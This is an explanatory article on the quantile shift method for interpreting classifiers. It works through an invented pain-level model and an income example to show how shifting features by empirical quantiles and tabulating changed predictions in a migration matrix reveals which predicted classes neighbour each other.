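# Explaining classifiers by shifting features of real data points and mapping which predicted classes lie next to each other

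## Predicted classes as regions of feature space

A classifier is a model that takes a description of something and returns one label from a fixed list. A bank's classifier might sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default, and a botanist's might use a few measurements of an iris to predict which of three species it is. Many modern classifiers are accurate but hard to interpret, because each output depends on thousands of fitted numbers. However, anyone with access to a classifier can run it on any input, and one family of explanation methods relies on this. An analyst takes real data points, changes one or a few of their values slightly (a perturbation), runs the model again, and records which predictions changed and to what.

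Gerharz, Groll and Schauberger proposed the quantile shift method (QSM) in the preprint *Deducing neighborhoods of classes from a fitted model* (2020), followed by a journal article of the same title in *AStA Advances in Statistical Analysis* (2024). QSM is meant to identify which of a fitted model's predicted classes lie next to each other when one increases or decreases a chosen feature.

### From features to regions

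A feature is one of the values that describe a case, such as a heart rate, an income or the width of a petal. A data point is a complete set of feature values for one patient, applicant or flower. The feature space is the set of all possible combinations of feature values. Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) write it as a product $\mathcal{X}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{X}_p$ for $p$ features in *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*. Each feature is one dimension, so two features give a plane and three give a volume, and every data point is a single location in that space. The space includes combinations that nobody has ever observed. For example, a medical classifier will return a label for a patient who is 190 cm tall and weighs 20 kg, because the calculation runs on any numbers entered.

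Most classifiers compute more than a label. For an input $x$ they estimate a predicted probability $\hat{\pi}_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and these probabilities add up to 1. The label then follows from a simple rule, which Gerharz and colleagues also adopt: predict the class with the highest probability,

$$k^*(x) = \arg\max_k \hat{\pi}_k(x).$$

This rule discards the probabilities, so the label can change when they shift slightly and stay the same when they shift a lot. Suppose a model gives a patient a probability of 0.40 for medium pain, 0.35 for high pain and 0.25 for no pain. The label is "medium pain", as it would be if medium pain had a probability of 0.98. If a small change to the input then lowers medium pain to 0.37 and raises high pain to 0.38, the label changes to "high pain". But if medium pain falls from 0.98 to 0.41, the label stays the same, provided that no other class reaches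 0.41.

A class region is the set of all locations in feature space that have the same predicted class. Meila (2023), in *Lecture I Predictor zoo*, calls this set a "decision region". According to *Decision Boundaries*, a teaching page hosted by Princeton's computer science department, a region can consist of two or more pieces that do not touch.

The shapes of the regions depend on the type of model. A linear classifier with two classes divides the space in two along a flat surface. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to the features, usually one feature at a time, and so divides the space into boxes. One class can cover several boxes that are far apart.

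The regions partition the feature space, so each location belongs to exactly one region. *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* (Mullins, 2019) defines a classifier as such a partition, regardless of how it was trained or what arithmetic it performs. Under this definition, a neural network and a list of rules are the same classifier if they have the same regions.

The decision boundary is the set of points at which the predicted class changes. Some texts describe it as the set of ties between classes, which is equivalent for many models. A minimum-distance classifier, for instance, stores one template per class and assigns each input to the nearest template, so its boundary runs through points equally far from two templates. A decision tree usually has no ties at its boundary, because the probability of a class can jump from 0.9 to 0.2 at a cut-off without passing through equality.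 Mullins either assigns the boundary points to one of the adjoining regions or puts them in a separate set with zero volume, and the choice makes no practical difference.

### A pain model with two features

Gerharz and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented model that uses two features, x1 and x2, to sort patients into three pain levels. They deliberately draw it without a scale on either axis, so the cut-offs below are an adaptation, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Both features run from 0 to 1 and are independent and uniform, so patients are spread evenly over the square and the share of patients in any rectangle equals its area.

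| x1 | x2 | Predicted class | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0.3 | any value | medium pain | 30% |
| above 0.3 | below 0.3 | no pain | 21% |
| above 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | medium pain | 28% |
| above 0.3 | above 0.7 | high pain | 21% |

The medium-pain region covers 58% of the square. It is a single piece shaped like a T lying on its side, with a vertical strip along the left edge and an arm reaching to the right edge. The no-pain region fills the lower right corner, and the high-pain region fills the upper right corner. The three classes' shares of the square are close to those in the original, where the model assigns 1,431 of 2,500 artificial patients to medium pain, 534 to high pain and 535 to no pain.

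The decision boundary consists of two bent lines, one around each corner. The line around the no-pain corner runs up x1 = 0.3 to x2 = 0.3, then turns right and follows x2 = 0.3 to the edge of the square. The line around the high-pain corner is its mirror image. Medium pain therefore borders both other classes, but no pain and high pain do not touch, because the arm of the T, which is 0.4 wide, lies between them.

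### Why the picture fails with fifty features

With two features, one drawing can show the entire model. An analyst who didn't know the model's rule could still closely approximate the drawing by laying a 100 by 100 grid over the square, running the model on all 10,000 points and colouring each by its predicted class. With fifty features, the same grid has $100^{50} = 10^{100}$ points. Even with only two values per feature, there are $2^{50}$ points, about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take about 36 years at a million queries a second. The resulting map would also have fifty dimensions, so it couldn't be drawn on paper.

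Slices that vary two of the fifty features and hold the other forty-eight fixed can miss whole classes. There are 1,225 possible pairs, and each drawing depends on the values at which the other features are held. In the pain model, for example, if x2 is held at its mean of 0.5 while x1 moves from 0 to 1, the prediction is always medium pain, and the other two classes never appear. Gerharz and colleagues raise essentially this objection, using their own version of the example, against a standard type of plot that fixes the remaining features at set values.

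Knowing how the model was trained does not help much either. A random forest, for example, is a common type of classifier that combines many decision trees. The training procedure grows each tree on a random resample of the data, considers only a random selection of the features at each split, and combines the trees' outputs by vote or average. The procedure involves little else, and it is the same for pain levels as for irises. The regions also depend on the particular data used for training, so nobody can work them out from the procedure alone.

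A single tree is often easy to read, like the pain model above with its three questions. A finished forest can also be read in principle, but it takes far more work. Gerharz and colleagues give the example of a forest with 500 trees, where a complete understanding would require looking at every split in every tree. If each tree had 100 splits, there would be 50,000 to look at. The reader would then have to overlay 500 different partitions and work out which class wins at each location.

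### Changing inputs and querying the model again

The alternative is to experiment on the model without examining its internals. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that a wide range of seemingly different explanation methods follow the same four stages, which give their framework its name. The analyst samples data points, intervenes by changing feature values, obtains the model's predictions for the changed points, and aggregates the results into a number, a table or a curve.

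The pain model can illustrate the four stages. Suppose, as Gerharz and colleagues do in their version, that x1 is heart rate and a physician is considering raising it through exercise, hoping to ease pain.

1. Sample four patients, with (x1, x2) at (0.25, 0.10), (0.25, 0.50), (0.25, 0.90) and (0.80, 0.50). The model predicts medium pain for all of them.
2. Add 0.1 to each patient's x1 and leave x2 as it is.
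3. Run the model on the changed points. The predictions are now no pain, medium pain, high pain and medium pain.
4. Summarise: of four medium-pain patients, two stay where they are, one moves to no pain and one to high pain.

Someone who had never seen the rule would learn from this that both other classes lie within 0.1 of some medium-pain patients in the direction of rising x1. The physician would learn that the predicted effect of a higher heart rate depends on x2 and is in the wrong direction for some patients. The experiment does not show whether real pain would change as predicted. Gerharz's slides *Decoding the Blackbox* show the same kind of experiment with a fixed step of 0.1 and four classes. QSM instead steps through the ranked data.

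Other methods carry out the four stages differently. Permutation feature importance shuffles the values of one feature among the data points and measures how much the model's errors increase. A partial dependence plot sets a feature to a series of values for every data point and averages the predictions at each value. Individual conditional expectation curves, anchors and counterfactual explanations also change inputs, and what they reveal about class regions is closer to what QSM reveals.

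Methods of this kind are model-agnostic. They need only the ability to run the model, so they apply equally to a forest, a neural network or a regression. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) describes the approach as treating the original model as a black box. Model-specific methods, such as reading the coefficients of a regression, work on only one type of model. With a model-agnostic method, an analyst can swap one model for another and keep the same form of explanation, an advantage that *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists first. However, the analyst learns how the model behaves only at the points he or she queries.

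A local explanation concerns the prediction for one data point, and a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. Scholbeck and colleagues define a global explanation as interpreting the model for the entire input space, whereas *Methods Overview* defines it as describing the model's average behaviour across a dataset. This difference affects how to read a map of classes where data are sparse. If every patient in the sample had x1 below 0.15, adding 0.1 would not move any of them past the cut-off at 0.3, and the summary would show medium pain before and after the shift for all of them. That summary would be accurate for those patients but would miss 42% of the square feature space.

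Each shift in QSM is local, since it changes one data point and compares two predictions. Counting the results over all data points gives a global summary, in the sense that it covers the whole dataset. Gerharz and colleagues also describe running the method on a narrow group of observations to get a more local explanation.

### Two meanings of "neighbourhood"

The word "neighbourhood" has two meanings in this literature. In much of the work on local explanation, it means the surroundings of one data point. Scholbeck and colleagues describe how LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a widely used method, perturbs a data point within a close neighbourhood of its original values and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Someone has to choose the size of that neighbourhood.

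The "neighborhoods" in the title of the QSM papers are relations between classes. Two classes are direct neighbours if their regions share a stretch of decision boundary that one can cross by changing the shifted features. This definition uses no radius, but it depends on which features one shifts. If the pain model had ignored x1 and divided the square into three horizontal bands by x2 alone, medium pain would still border both other classes, but changing x1 would not cross a boundary.

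The patient at (0.80, 0.50) shows how much the two meanings can differ. The prediction is medium pain everywhere within 0.1 of this patient, although the class "medium pain" has two neighbouring classes. A patient at (0.80, 0.32) has the same predicted class, and therefore the same neighbouring classes, but a small decrease in x2 changes the prediction to no pain.

It is safest to use "surroundings" for points and "neighbours" for classes, especially because QSM probes the surroundings of many data points, in one chosen direction, to find out which classes are neighbours. The distance each point is moved therefore matters. In the pain model, lowering x2 by 0.1 moves some high-pain patients into medium pain. Lowering it by 0.5 moves some of them over the arm of the T and into no pain, a class that high pain does not border anywhere.

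## How the quantile shift method moves a data point

Before rerunning the model, QSM moves each value by a fixed share of the ranked data, rather than by a fixed amount like the 0.1 added to every patient's x1 in the pain model. If 100 patients are ranked by heart rate, a shift of 0.05 gives each of them the heart rate of the patient five places higher, however many beats per minute that adds.

### Why a fixed amount fails

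Gerharz and colleagues object to shifting a feature by a fixed amount for two reasons. First, a model can usually learn more decision boundaries where a feature has many data points close together, because it has more examples there. A step small enough for that part of the range may cross no boundaries where data points are sparse, while a step large enough for the sparse part may skip whole classes in the dense part. Second, adding a fixed amount creates values that nobody has observed, some of which may be impossible. The model has to extrapolate to these values, so its predictions for them may mean very little.

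Income is a good example of the density problem. According to the Office for National Statistics, median UK household income before taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size, was £38,900 in the financial year ending 2024. The mean was £9,600 for the poorest fifth of people and £116,600 for the richest fifth. Half of the distribution lies below £38,900, while the mean for the richest fifth is £77,700 above it. An extra £10,000 would roughly double the income of a typical household in the poorest fifth but add less than 9% to the income of one in the richest.

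Measuring the step in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely values spread around their mean) helps to compare features with different units, such as pounds and years. But each feature has only one standard deviation, so within a feature the step is still a fixed amount. Take ten invented households with incomes, in thousands of pounds, of 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30, 36, 44, 70 and 230. The standard deviation is about £66,000, so a step of a fifth of that is about £13,000.

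| Income (£000) | Income plus £13,000 (£000) | Households overtaken | Income after moving up one place (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27 | 3 | 18 |
| 30 | 43 | 1 | 36 |
| 70 | 83 | 0 | 230 |

If a classifier had cut-offs at £16,000 and £24,000, the household on £14,000 would skip the class between them. The step size also depends heavily on the household on £230,000. Without it, the standard deviation would be about £18,000, and everyone else's step would shrink by more than two thirds.

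Features with several peaks cause a similar problem. Suppose half of the values lie between 0 and 2 and the other half between 100 and 102. The standard deviation is about 50, so shifting by even a tenth of it would move every point in the lower group into the empty gap. With 100 data points and a shift of ten places, QSM keeps forty of the fifty lower points inside their group and moves the other ten to the upper group.

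Quantile shifts also have a drawback, shown in the last row of the table. Moving up one place adds £4,000 to one household's income and £160,000 to another's, and QSM treats both as shifts of the same size. This is reasonable for exploring a model's class regions, but less suitable for finding out how a £5,000 pay rise would affect a credit decision, since no single q corresponds to £5,000 for everyone.

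### From a value to a position and back

To apply QSM, an analyst goes through six steps.

1. Choose the set $M$ of features to shift, often just one, and give each a shift size $q$ between -1 and 1. All other features keep their values.
2. For each data point, look up the share of the data at or below its value.
3. Add $q$ to that share.
4. If the sum exceeds 1, replace it with 1.
5. Find the smallest value whose own share is at least as large as the result, and put it in place of the old value.
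6. Run the model on the changed data point, and record the predicted class before and after.

These steps describe an upward shift. A downward shift needs a modification.

The share in step 2 is the empirical distribution function. LibreTexts' *Distribution and Quantile Functions*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, defines it for $n$ observed values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as

$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : x_i \le x\},$$

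where # stands for "the number of". Its graph is a staircase. It stays flat between observed values and jumps at each of them, by $1/n$ if the value occurs once and by $2/n$ if it occurs twice.

Step 5 needs the reverse operation, from a share to a value. A staircase has no ordinary inverse, because most heights between 0 and 1 fall in the middle of a jump, where no value of $x$ has exactly that share. The usual solution is a generalised inverse, also called the quantile function:

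$$\hat F^{-1}(\alpha) = \inf\{x : \hat F(x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Here "inf" (infimum) means the lowest point of the set. Reading the graph from left to right, one takes the first $x$ at which the staircase reaches or passes the height $\alpha$. For data point $i$ and feature $l$, the upward shift is then

$$\tilde x_{i,l} = \hat F_l^{-1}\big(\min\{\hat F_l(x_{i,l}) + q_l,\ 1\}\big), \qquad 0 < q_l \le 1.$$

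Gerharz and colleagues illustrate their shifts with the values 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5. With $q = 2/7$, the calculation runs as follows.

| Value | Share at or below it | Share plus 2/7 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 5/7 | 4 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 6/7 | 4 |
| 4 | 6/7 | 8/7, so 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 9/7, so 1 | 5 |

The value 2 moves to 4 because the share at 3 is 4/7, less than 5/7. The whole list becomes 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5.

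Every new value already occurs in the data, because the staircase rises only at observed values and so first reaches any given height at one of them. Without the cap in step 4, the formula would have nothing to return for a share of 8/7, since no value has that share. The cap also keeps the largest observed value where it is, so a shift never goes beyond the range of the data. However, the guarantee applies to each feature separately, so a new value may still be unrealistic in combination with the unchanged values of the other features.

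The cap causes some crowding at the top. If 100 different values each move up ten places, the highest eleven all end at the maximum, and the lowest ten values disappear. Each value in between still occurs once.

In the pain model, where patients are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of $q = 0.1$ is almost the same as adding 0.1. The two differ only for patients with x1 above 0.9, because adding 0.1 would take them past 1, while QSM stops at the largest observed value.

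### Why moving down needs its own rule

Subtracting a small shift in the same formula, instead of adding it, does not lower a value. For example, the value 2 in the list above has a share of 3/7. Subtracting any amount smaller than 1/7 leaves a share between 2/7 and 3/7, and the first value whose share reaches that level is still 2. The same happens with every value in the list, whereas an equally small upward shift changes every value except the maximum.

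This happens because $\hat F$ gives the height at the top of a jump. From there, even a tiny increase leads to the next jump, but a decrease must first cover the full height of the current one. The jump at 2 is 2/7 high because 2 occurs twice, so reaching the value 1 requires subtracting at least 2/7.

Larger shifts do change values under plain subtraction, but by too little. The list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 is symmetric around 3, so a downward shift should be the mirror image of an upward shift of the same size. With $q = 2/7$, the upward result was 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, and its mirror image is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4. Plain subtraction gives 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, where both 4s become 3 instead of 2.

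Gerharz and colleagues solve this in their 2024 article by flipping the feature's sign. They multiply all values by -1, which reverses their order, then shift the flipped values upward by $|q|$ and change the sign back:

$$\tilde x_{i,l} = -\hat F_{-l}^{-1}\big(\min\{\hat F_{-l}(-x_{i,l}) + |q_l|,\ 1\}\big), \qquad -1 \le q_l < 0.$$

Here $\hat F_{-l}$ is the empirical distribution function of the flipped feature. The value 4 flips to -4. Three of the seven flipped values (-5, -4 and -4) are at or below -4, so its share is 3/7. Adding 2/7 gives 5/7. The share is 4/7 at -3 and 6/7 at -2, so -4 moves to -2, the first value where the share reaches at least 5/7. Changing the sign back gives 2.

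Another way to lower a value is a preimage rule. In mathematics, the preimage of a value is the set of inputs that a function sends to it, so the rule runs the upward shift backwards. If $U(z)$ is the value that $z$ reaches after an upward shift of $|q|$, one can write the downward shift of $x$ as

$$\min\{z : U(z) \ge x\},$$

where $z$ ranges over the observed values. With a shift of 2/7, both 2 and 3 move up to 4, so 4 moves down to the smaller of the two, which is 2. No value moves up to 3. The smallest value that reaches at least 3 is 2, and so 3 also moves down to 2.

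| Original list | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, 2/7 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain subtraction of 2/7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sign flip, -2/7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Preimage rule, -2/7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The two remedies agree here and for any other list. The proof uses a property of quantile functions that LibreTexts derives: $F^{-1}(p) \le x$ if and only if $p \le F(x)$. Let $s$ be the share of data strictly below $x$. By this property, an upward shift from $z$ lands below $x$ exactly when $\hat F(z) + |q| \le s$. The preimage rule therefore returns the smallest observed $z$ with $\hat F(z) > s - |q|$. The sign flip returns the largest observed $z$ for which the share strictly below $z$ is at most $s - |q|$. These are the same value because the share strictly below any observed value equals the share at or below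 the previous one. If $|q|$ is larger than $s$, both rules return the minimum.

### Setting the shift size in places

A shift is often easier to think of as a number of places $v$ in the ranked data. If all $n$ values are different, $q = v/n$ moves each value up $v$ places, or to the maximum if there are fewer than $v$ places above it. Any $q$ between 0 and $1/n$ has the same effect as $1/n$, because even the smallest increase moves a value up to the next one in the ranking.

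The same $q$ moves a data point by more places in a larger data set. Gerharz and colleagues imagine a model that predicts which sport a child plays from features such as height. With 100 children, $q = 0.01$ gives each child the height of the next taller child. With 10,000 children, it moves each child up by 100 places, although the increase in centimetres should be similar if heights have a similar distribution. Whether to hold $q$ or the number of places constant depends on the question, and in particular on whether the analyst is looking for direct neighbours.

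Repeated values also affect how far a given $q$ moves a data point. If the next higher value occurs ten times, its jump has a height of $10/n$, and the data point moves past that value only if $q$ is greater than $10/n$.

With $v/n$, the sum in step 3 falls exactly on the edge of a jump, where a tiny rounding error can change the result. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so in standard double-precision arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Suppose there are ten different values and the analyst wants to move the lowest one up by two places. Its share is 0.1, and adding 0.2 should lead to the third value, whose share is 0.3. But the computed sum is slightly more than 0.3, so the program returns the fourth value instead.

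Gerharz and colleagues therefore recommend $q = v/(n+1)$. In the example this is 2/11, and the sum is about 0.28, safely between 0.2 and 0.3, so the program returns the third value. In general,

$$\frac{v-1}{n} < \frac{v}{n+1} < \frac{v}{n}.$$

All shares are multiples of $1/n$, so the slightly smaller shift always ends strictly inside the intended jump. The shift sizes in the article therefore have unusual denominators. For the 2,500 artificial patients in the pain example, a shift of 250 places is $q = 250/2501$.

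### Two ways to treat tied values

Ties are data points with the same value of the shifted feature. They arise from rounding and from the many features that are counts or scores with only a few possible values. Truly continuous measurements would hardly ever produce them.

The formulas above move all tied points together, an approach that Gerharz and colleagues call "shift all ties". If ten patients share a heart rate of 70 and the next higher rate is 71, the smallest possible shift moves all ten to 71. If their heart rates differed slightly, the same shift would move only the highest to 71, and each of the others would move to the rate of the patient just above. Tied patients therefore move too far compared with patients whose values are unique. The feature's distribution also changes throughout its range, because whole blocks of data move together from one value to another. Gerharz and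 colleagues regard this change as a warning sign of improbable feature combinations.

It also distorts the number of changed predictions. If the tied points lie beside a decision boundary, they all cross it at once, so a count of ten may be due only to rounding.

In the alternative, "repeatedly shift ties randomly", the analyst puts the tied points in a random order, gives each its own place in the ranking, shifts them, and repeats this with new random orders. Data points with unique values move the same way each time. The analyst then divides the final counts by the number of repetitions to make them comparable with the size of the data set.

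Shifting the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 up by one place shows the difference. If all tied points shift, the result is 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. If ties are ordered randomly, one of the 2s takes the other's place and stays at 2, while the other moves to 3. The same happens with the 4s, so the result is 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, which is the original list without the 1 and with an extra 5. Which 2 moves to 3 varies between repetitions. If $t$ points are tied and the shift is $v$ places, with $v$ smaller than $t$, each point changes value in $v/t$ of the repetitions on average. One of the ten patients with a heart rate of 70 would move each time, so each patient would move in about a tenth of the repetitions.

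Random ordering makes the counts respond more smoothly to $q$, but within a single repetition it treats identical values unequally and can miss a neighbouring class. Gerharz and colleagues illustrate this with three data points that have the same x1 and all lie close to a boundary. If all ties move together by the smallest possible shift, all three predictions change and the analyst finds two neighbouring classes. If the three values differ very slightly, the same shift changes only one prediction, and the analyst misses one of the two classes. A shift of two places finds both again. Repeating the procedure makes a miss less likely because a different tied point may move each time, but each repetition requires a run of the model.

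Gerharz and colleagues generally prefer the random version, but think shifting all ties is enough when fine control over $q$ doesn't matter. On their yeast protein data, the two procedures give different counts but find the same neighbours. The reason for the ties also seems to matter. If rounding has hidden real differences, a random order is a plausible substitute for the lost ranking. But if the feature is the number of children in a household, two households with two children are equal, and moving one of them from two to two does not test the model.

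### Several features and categories

An analyst can shift several features at once. Each feature has its own empirical distribution function and its own $q$, so one can rise while another falls. In the pain example, Gerharz and colleagues raise x1 by 750 places while lowering x2 by 750.

A joint shift can cross a boundary that neither single shift crosses. In the adapted pain model, the predicted class for a patient at (0.25, 0.50) is medium pain. Raising x1 by 0.3 gives (0.55, 0.50), and lowering x2 by 0.3 gives (0.25, 0.20). The prediction is still medium pain in both cases. Making both changes gives (0.55, 0.20), and the prediction becomes no pain. To find out whether such a result depends on the combination, the analyst has to run the single shifts too. Trying every combination is impractical because eight features that can each rise, fall or stay the same give 6,560 possible shifts for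 a single shift size.

The categories of a feature such as blood group or region have no natural position between 0 and 1, so the analyst picks a switch by hand, for instance from blood group A to blood group B, without using the shift size $q$. Gerharz and colleagues treat ordered categories the same way. A feature with five categories allows twenty such switches, and the formulas do not define which of them are small.

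### Which data set supplies the positions

The empirical distribution function can come from the data used to fit the model, from part of that data, or from a new data set. Gerharz and colleagues use this choice to make the explanation more global or more local.

The choice changes the meaning of $q$. Among all ten households in the income example, a shift of 0.25 moves the household on £10,000 up to £22,000. If the analyst uses only the four poorest households, the same shift moves it to £14,000, since a quarter of four households is one place. The household on £22,000 cannot move up because it already has the highest income in the smaller data set. A local analysis therefore never leaves the range of the chosen group, and it will miss any class that begins just above that range.

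The analyst can avoid this by shifting only the households of interest while taking their positions from the full data set. Then the household on £22,000 moves up to £26,000 with $q = 0.1$. The same approach works for a single patient or applicant.

An upward shift can lower a value when the shifted point is not part of the data used to calculate the positions. Suppose a new household has an income of £300,000, more than any of the ten. Its share is already 1, so the formula returns the largest observed value, £230,000, which lowers the household's income by £70,000.

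## Reading neighbouring classes from changed predictions

Each data point has one predicted class before a shift and one after it. QSM counts these pairs in a table, which for 2,500 patients holds 2,500 pairs.

### The migration matrix

The migration matrix has one row for each predicted class before the shift and one column for each predicted class after it. If $\tilde x_i$ is the shifted version of data point $x_i$, the entry in row A and column B is

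$$n_{A\to B} = \#\{i : k^*(x_i) = A \ \text{and}\ k^*(\tilde x_i) = B\}.$$

Each cell in the table counts the data points that the model assigns to one class, A, before the shift and to a class B after it. Points that keep their class are on the diagonal. The table looks like a confusion matrix, which compares a classifier's predictions with the true labels, but it contains only predictions, so an analyst can produce it for unlabelled data.

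Raising x1 by 0.1 for 2,500 patients in the adapted pain model moves only the 250 with x1 between 0.2 and 0.3 across the cut-off at 0.3. About 30% of these have x2 above 0.7 and move to high pain, and another 30% have x2 below 0.3 and move to no pain. The remaining 40% cross along the arm of the T, where the prediction is medium pain on both sides of the cut-off. The table gives the expected counts, followed in brackets by the counts Gerharz and colleagues obtained from their own version.

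| Before the shift | High pain after | Medium pain after | No pain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pain | 525 (534) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Medium pain | 75 (73) | 1,300 (1,286) | 75 (72) |
| No pain | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 525 (535) |

In the original counts, raising the heart rate worsens the predicted pain level of 73 patients and improves that of 72. A physician who hopes to ease pain this way would miss these changes by looking only at the average. If the three pain levels were scored as 1, 2 and 3, the average predicted level would rise by only 1/2500, and the treatment would appear to do nothing.

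### Drawing the matrix as a chord diagram

Gerharz and colleagues draw their matrices as chord diagrams with circlize, an R package. Each class gets a section of a circle's circumference. Each nonzero entry becomes a band from one section to another, or back to the same section if the points keep their class. According to circlize's *Chapter 14 The chordDiagram() function*, a band's width is proportional to the matrix entry, and a section's width is the total of everything that leaves or enters the class.

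The smallest example has two classes, A and B, with ten points each. All ten points in A stay there, while nine points in B stay and one moves to A. Each point takes up one unit in the class where it starts and one in the class where it ends, so the circle has 40 units for 20 points. The section for A is 21 units wide because 10 points start there and 11 end there. The section for B is 19 units wide because 10 points start there and 9 end there.

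This layout makes the changed predictions hard to see when most points keep their class. In the pain example, the circle has 5,000 units, and the band for the 73 patients who move to high pain covers about five degrees at each end. If an analyst sets the diagonal to zero before drawing, the same band covers about a quarter of the circumference at each end. However, circlize's *Chapter 15 Advanced usage of chordDiagram()* notes that the program normally scales the bands to the total of the matrix. Without the diagonal, a shift that moved one patient to high pain and one to no pain would therefore look almost the same as a shift that moved 73 and 72, and only the numbers on the axis would show the difference.

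The same classes appear in the rows and the columns, so a band between medium pain and high pain could represent a change in either direction. The package can show the direction by adding arrows or giving the two ends of a band different heights.

In *CHORDination*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) showed 90 participants chord diagrams of migration between countries, with 6, 10 or 16 sections. Participants made significantly more errors with 16 sections than with 6 or 10, and one described comparing the smaller flows as mostly guesswork. In a QSM diagram, the small flows are usually the ones that matter. Wang and colleagues recommend printing the numbers on the diagram when exact values are important. They also cite a 2023 comparison by Gutwin and colleagues, which suggested that chord diagrams are less effective than Sankey diagrams, where bands run between columns. A Sankey diagram would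 suit a migration matrix well, with the classes before the shift on the left and those after it on the right. For a handful of classes, though, the table itself is probably easiest to read.

### How a large shift skips a class

Now raise x1 by 0.3 and lower x2 by 0.3 at the same time. Every high-pain patient starts with x2 above 0.7 and ends with x2 between 0.4 and 0.7, so all 525 move to medium pain. Medium-pain patients move to no pain if their x2 is below 0.6. That applies to 60% of the patients in the left strip and to three quarters of those in the arm:

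$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.39.$$

This is 975 of the 2,500 patients. Gerharz and colleagues shift both features by 750 places. The prediction then changes from high to medium pain for 534 patients and from medium to no pain for 986. In their matrix, no patient is predicted to be in high pain after the shift.

Medium pain has a high-pain neighbour in this direction, but a shift of 0.3 can miss it. For example, the model predicts medium pain for a patient at (0.25, 0.95). A joint shift of 0.1 moves the patient to (0.35, 0.85), where the model predicts high pain. A joint shift of 0.3 moves the same patient to (0.55, 0.65), where the model predicts medium pain again. The patient enters the high-pain region when the shift exceeds 0.05 and leaves it at 0.25. The matrix for a shift of 0.3 therefore counts this patient on the diagonal, among those whose predicted class did not change.

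The adapted model is simple enough to work out the expected counts for any joint shift.

| Change of class | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium to high pain | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium to no pain | 275 | 600 | 975 | 1,300 |
| High to medium pain | 175 | 350 | 525 | 350 |
| High to no pain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 175 |

For a shift of $t$ up to 0.3, the number of patients who move from medium to high pain is $2500\,t\,(0.3 - t)$. A longer shift carries more patients past x1 = 0.3, but also carries more of them down out of the high-pain region. The count peaks at about 56 when $t$ is 0.15 and then falls to zero. A shift of 0.5 also moves 175 patients from high pain to no pain, although those two regions do not touch.

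Each of these counts is correct for its own size of shift. If the physician has a drug that really changes both features by 0.3, the matrix for 0.3 gives the model's prediction for that treatment, which is that no patient ends up in high pain. But it would matter to the physician that the model predicts about 50 patients in high pain for a drug with a third of the effect. Gerharz and colleagues make the same distinction between shift sizes when they describe the relationship found by their large shift as a "general closeness" instead of a direct neighbourhood.

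### What a nonzero count proves

If $n_{A\to B}$ is at least 1 for two different classes A and B, then the shift changes the prediction for at least one data point from A to B. Any continuous path from that point's old position to its new one must leave the region of A and so cross a decision boundary.

The argument does not establish which class comes next after A. A and B share a boundary on the route if the prediction changes only once along it, but a third class may lie between them if it changes more than once. QSM runs the model only at the two ends of the route, so the matrix is the same in both cases. This is why the 175 patients above are counted under "high to no pain".

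Gerharz and colleagues therefore suggest reading a nonzero count as "exists above" when the analyst has raised a feature and "exists below" when the analyst has lowered it. For a single raised feature, "exists above" means that the model predicts A for at least one data point and would predict B for that point if the feature were higher by the chosen shift and all others stayed the same. This reading needs no assumption about the type of model. Whether B is also a direct neighbour of A depends on how short the shift was.

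Even a short joint shift can mislead, because two regions may touch only at a corner. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of points where an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one to the other. A corner point can satisfy this definition, but classes that meet only there share no stretch of boundary, so they are not direct neighbours in the sense used here. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that a linear model with four classes can divide the plane like the panes of a window, leaving some pairs of classes with no shared border.

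Suppose the four panes meet at (0.5, 0.5) and the data are spread evenly over the square. The lower left and upper right panes touch only at that point, but raising both features by $t$ moves a share $t^2$ of all points from the first to the second. With 2,500 points and a shift of 0.1, that is 25 points, which an analyst could mistake for good evidence of a shared border. Repeating the analysis with half the shift can reveal the mistake. The diagonal count falls to about a quarter, from 25 to 6, while the count from the lower left to the lower right pane, which do share a border, falls only from 100 to 56.

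### What a zero leaves open

A zero can arise in at least four ways, and nothing in the matrix distinguishes them.

- The regions do not touch. No pain and high pain are an example.
- The regions touch, but the shift goes the wrong way. Raising x1 moves nobody from high to medium pain, while lowering x1 by 0.1 moves about 75 patients.
- The shift is too long and carries every point past the neighbouring class, as the joint shift of 0.3 does.
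- No data point lies close enough to the shared boundary to cross it.

The last of these depends partly on luck. If 0.1% of all possible patients lie where the shift would take them from A to B, the chance that a random sample of 2,500 patients includes none of them is $0.999^{2500}$, or about 8%. With a sample of 100, the chance is about 90%.

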